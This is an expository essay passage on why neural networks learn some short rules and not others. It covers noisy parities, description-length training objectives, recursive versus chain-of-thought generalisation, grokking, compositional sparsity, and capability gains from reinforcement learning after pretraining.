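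Linear algebra is sensitive to noise. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a set of 100 equations will be entirely correct only about once in 38,000 times, and a single wrong equation can spoil the solution. With 100 bits, a learner can try many sets of equations, but with 1,000 bits it would need about 6 × 10^45 attempts.

In 2000, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman introduced a method that takes 2^(n/log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, and researchers had published no better general method by 2025. Cryptographers have built encryption on the assumption that nobody can do much better. A related problem, with arithmetic modulo a larger number, underlies the encryption standard ML-KEM.

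The inputs also affect how hard the rule is to learn. If each bit is 1 only a tenth of the time, each of the ten relevant bits has a correlation of about 8% with the label, while the other 90 have none. A few thousand examples are enough to identify the relevant bits, although the rule still takes 44 bits to describe. In 2023 Elisabetta Cornacchia and Elchanan Mossel proved that networks can learn parities faster if training starts with such lopsided inputs.

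### A short solution that training misses

Ordinary training doesn't optimize for a short description of the network, so it might be unsurprising that it fails to find one. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) tried to make description length the goal. Their objective applies the two-part code of MDL to transformers, with the weights as the hypothesis, whereas CompressARC didn't count the weights in its description length.

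It is hard to choose a code for the weights that captures every kind of regularity. Shaw and colleagues prove that a suitable code exists. Their proof uses some of a transformer's weights as an interpreter, which runs a program stored in a series of extra input tokens. Encoding a program of l bits then takes l bits plus a constant, however large the network is. As the network gets more layers and more room for the program, the shortest total code length therefore approaches the shortest that any two-part code could achieve, up to a constant.

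Shaw and colleagues also built a version that gradient descent can minimise. It groups the weights around a few shared values and assigns fewer bits to weights that don't need to be precise. They tested it on an easier parity problem, where the task is to determine whether the number of 1s in the whole string is odd. The test strings were longer than those in the training data. For comparison, they built a solution by hand, using a tool that translates ordinary programs into transformer weights.

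| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | Not counted | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50% on the longer strings. The objective favours the working solution, since its description is about 3,200 times shorter, but training from random weights didn't find it. Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler network that only had to copy its input. The code for the weights was supposed to settle on several narrow clusters of values, but it collapsed into a single broad one.

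This directly demonstrates that aiming for a short description and finding one are different problems. But it covers only one main task and one family of codes, and a better training method might find one.

### Short rules that fail on new kinds of problem

Even a learner that always finds the shortest rule can choose the wrong one. The Occam theorem guarantees accuracy only on new cases from the same source as the training data. Suppose a learner has to recognise strings of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and its training data contain every string of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two strings fits all the data and may well be shorter than a program that counts, but it fails on 000111.

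*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies such shortcuts in models that evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1) step by step, with arithmetic modulo 10. A chain-of-thought model writes all its steps in one long text and can read all of it at every step. A recursive model opens a separate text for each smaller expression, such as double(2), and passes back only the answer.

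They prove that the choice makes little difference on new problems from the same source. A chain-of-thought transformer can imitate the recursive one with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more weights, so the Occam bound on its error rises by at most a constant factor.

They also prove that a rule's shortness can be a warning sign that its answers depend on the surrounding text. Suppose a rule that reads the whole text fits the training data and is shorter than any rule that reads only the current expression and fits equally well. Then the shorter rule must change its answer for at least one expression in the training data when that expression appears alone. Otherwise, a learner could apply it to each expression separately, and it would be a rule that reads only the current expression and fits equally well, contradicting the assumption that every such rule is longer.

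In the main experiment, both models had the same six-layer design and trained on problems whose written-out steps took up to 595 tokens. The table shows how often each model got the final answer right on new problems.

| Length, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive model | Chain-of-thought model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
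| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data to find out what the chain-of-thought model had learned. In one case, a value from an earlier step always equalled the final answer during training. The model solved every new problem in which the two values still matched. When they no longer matched, it was right 7.0% of the time and gave the earlier value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model was right 87.3% of the time. Across six kinds of shortcut, the chain-of-thought model scored between 0.3% and 14.7%, and the recursive model between 86.0% and 99.7%.

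The experiments show that a network that could represent the right rule learned a different one that fitted the training data equally well. They measured accuracy, so they don't show directly that the planted shortcuts had shorter descriptions inside the network. The recursive model avoided the shortcuts because its designers supplied part of the structure themselves. They knew that the value of an expression doesn't depend on the text around it, so they hid that text from the model.

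### From memorising to computing

Sometimes a network first memorises its training data and finds a general rule much later, which researchers call grokking. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tracked the description length of small transformers during grokking. The networks learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113 from 20% or 30% of the 12,769 possible equations.

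A network's weights are full of random detail left over from training, which makes a compressed copy far larger than it needs to be. DeMoss and colleagues therefore rounded the weights and simplified the tables that hold them, as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount. They then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. The resulting descriptions were 30 to 40 times shorter than those produced by compressing the raw weights.

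By this measure, complexity rose while the networks memorised the training equations and fell as they began to solve new ones. The fall happened only in networks trained with regularisation, which adds terms to training that discourage large or intricate weights. Without it, the networks stayed complex and never generalised. Rounding alone was too crude to show the pattern in every task.

The result fits Occam's razor, but the regularisation pushes the weights towards simplicity, so the experiment doesn't establish that the fall in complexity caused the generalisation. The final networks were also too complex for the Occam theorem to explain their success. With 2,554 training equations, the version of the theorem that allows for errors guarantees nothing unless the network can be described in fewer than about 7,400 bits. DeMoss and colleagues report that none of their networks was simple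 enough for a meaningful guarantee, although other researchers had obtained one for large language models, which train on far more data.

The networks learned to exploit structure. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. It represented numbers as angles and added them by rotating around a circle, which returns to the start after 113. They also found that this mechanism had grown gradually during training, well before the network suddenly improved on new equations. The network could strengthen the general rule while it still relied on memorised answers, which a parity on random inputs doesn't allow.

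### Functions built from small parts

Tomaso Poggio, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed that the structure deep networks exploit is compositional sparsity. A function is compositionally sparse if it can be built by combining simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables. For example, a function of eight variables might combine them in pairs, combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two.

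A deep network can need far fewer weights when its arrangement matches the structure of the function. Approximating an arbitrary function of d variables to within an error of ε can take about ε^(−d/m) weights, where m measures how smooth the function is. Hrushikesh Mhaskar and Poggio proved that if the function combines its variables in pairs, a deep network with the same arrangement needs only about (d − 1) × ε^(−2/m). For eight variables, an error of 0.1 and m = 1, this reduces the number of weights from about 100 million to 700, ignoring constants. A network with one layer of computing units between input and output can't achieve this reduction in general.

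Poggio and colleagues also argue that nearly every practical problem has this structure, because every function that a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. A computer calculates through a series of operations on a few bits each, and those operations are the simple parts.

In 2024 Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on artificial data in which a class label expands into symbols, each symbol into further symbols, and so on down to the input. The number of examples needed grew only polynomially with the size of the input for deep networks, but exponentially for shallow ones. The deep networks succeeded by learning which groups of neighbouring symbols were interchangeable, which was possible because interchangeable groups had the same correlation with the label.

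But the definition's breadth is also its main weakness. Compositionally sparse functions include the parity of ten bits, which nine two-bit operations can compute, and a pseudorandom function with a secret key. Networks can represent both compactly but can't learn either from random examples. Compositional sparsity therefore explains why a small enough network exists for a problem, but not whether training can find it. Poggio and several colleagues acknowledged in a 2025 paper that important questions about learnability and optimisation remain.

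In 2021, Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues identified part of what is missing. Suppose we replace the parity label with the sum of the parities of the first relevant bit, the first two, the first three and so on up to all ten, each written as +1 or −1. The first bit now correlates with the target on its own. Once the network has found it, the second becomes easier to detect, and so on through the tenth.

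Abbe and colleagues called this arrangement a staircase, and proved that gradient-based training can learn such functions in polynomial time with a suitable network. Specifying the order of the input bits lengthens the description from about 44 bits to 66. But the longer rule is much easier to find, because its steps serve the same purpose as the lamps on the lock that opens one block at a time.

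### More ability from the same loss

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and the training makes whatever led to success more likely. Many models also learn to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Kaplan (2026) emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss developers report comes from the pretrained model, so it doesn't depend on this later stage.

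The gains from the later stage have been large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index that combines many benchmarks, and the reasoning model o3 scored 149. Epoch AI, a research group that produces such an index, lists o3 at 147, which hardly changes the comparison. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning.

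Ivanov's study fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year between January 2025 and July 2026, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. About half the progress (with an error range of 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than lower loss. The release date stands in for all improvements other than lower loss, so the study can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the rest.

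The timing of progress supports the same conclusion. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) notes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning explains both changes.

Loss misses so much partly because hard problems make up a tiny share of any text. Suppose a text of 2,000 tokens ends with a one-token answer to a difficult question. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand needs about ten bits to encode it, while a model that gives it a probability of one needs none. This difference changes the average loss by only 0.005 bits per token, less than half a percent of the latest losses in OpenAI's record. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI also reports that chain-of-thought reasoning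 doesn't reduce a model's loss.

Reasoning at run time helps because a transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. To do more, it has to write out intermediate results as additional tokens and use them as input. In 2024 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with enough of these intermediate steps can compute anything a computer can compute in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe it can't do this without them. A model may therefore have learned a method and still be unable to carry it out in a single step.

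Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as letting the model use it, which favours the compression view. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found evidence for this in mathematics and programming. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their pretrained versions with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models solved as many problems or more when both had hundreds of attempts. The later training had therefore mostly helped the models find, in fewer attempts, solutions they could already produce. However, another group reported the same year that much longer reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that the original model failed on however often it tried.

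But finding an answer on the first attempt instead of the two-hundredth saves a lot of searching, so it counts as exploiting structure. On Yue's account, the pretrained model is related to its answers roughly as the rules of Rubik's cube are related to the solutions. Reinforcement learning also compresses, since it trains the model to predict its own successful solutions, but producing those solutions takes computing time, as it did with AlphaZero's games.

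### Approximate Solomonoff predictors or specialised learners?

These results support two accounts of why neural networks work. The first is that they are tractable approximations to Solomonoff's predictor, in that they search a vast range of programs, favour simple ones and improve with more data and computing power.

Neural networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues chose the weights of small networks at random and recorded which functions of seven input bits they computed. There are 2^128 such functions, so if all were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. Some simple functions appeared many times, and a function's frequency tended to fall exponentially with its complexity. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of randomly generated programs. Larger networks predicted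 this output better, and some of what they learned carried over to other tasks.

On the other account, networks are suited to learning one kind of structure, which happens to be common in the data people care about. The structure must be learnable in parts, so that small changes to the weights bring small improvements, and learning the earlier parts makes the later ones easier to find.

The two accounts differ on how hard the hidden parity should be to learn. Solomonoff's predictor would learn it easily. Its total expected squared error would be at most about 15, plus a constant that depends on the choice of machine, and this limit would rise only slightly if a tenth of the labels were wrong. Gradient descent needs around 10^13 examples. Penalizing running time, as Levin search does, doesn't explain the difference, because the rule takes only a few steps to apply. The parity is short to describe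 and fast to compute, but a partly correct version of it gives no sign of being partly correct. The second account therefore fits the evidence better, and the networks' preference for simple functions only partly explains their success.

Training data can widen the range of what networks can learn, however, by supplying the missing signals. Suppose each example of the parity also shows a running result after each of the ten relevant bits. The first result is the first bit, and each later one depends on the previous result and one more bit. A learner then has to test at most 955 possibilities in total, instead of 1.7 × 10^13. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time from examples with such intermediate results. People often write down intermediate results in proofs, worked exercises and code comments, and language models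 train on all of these.
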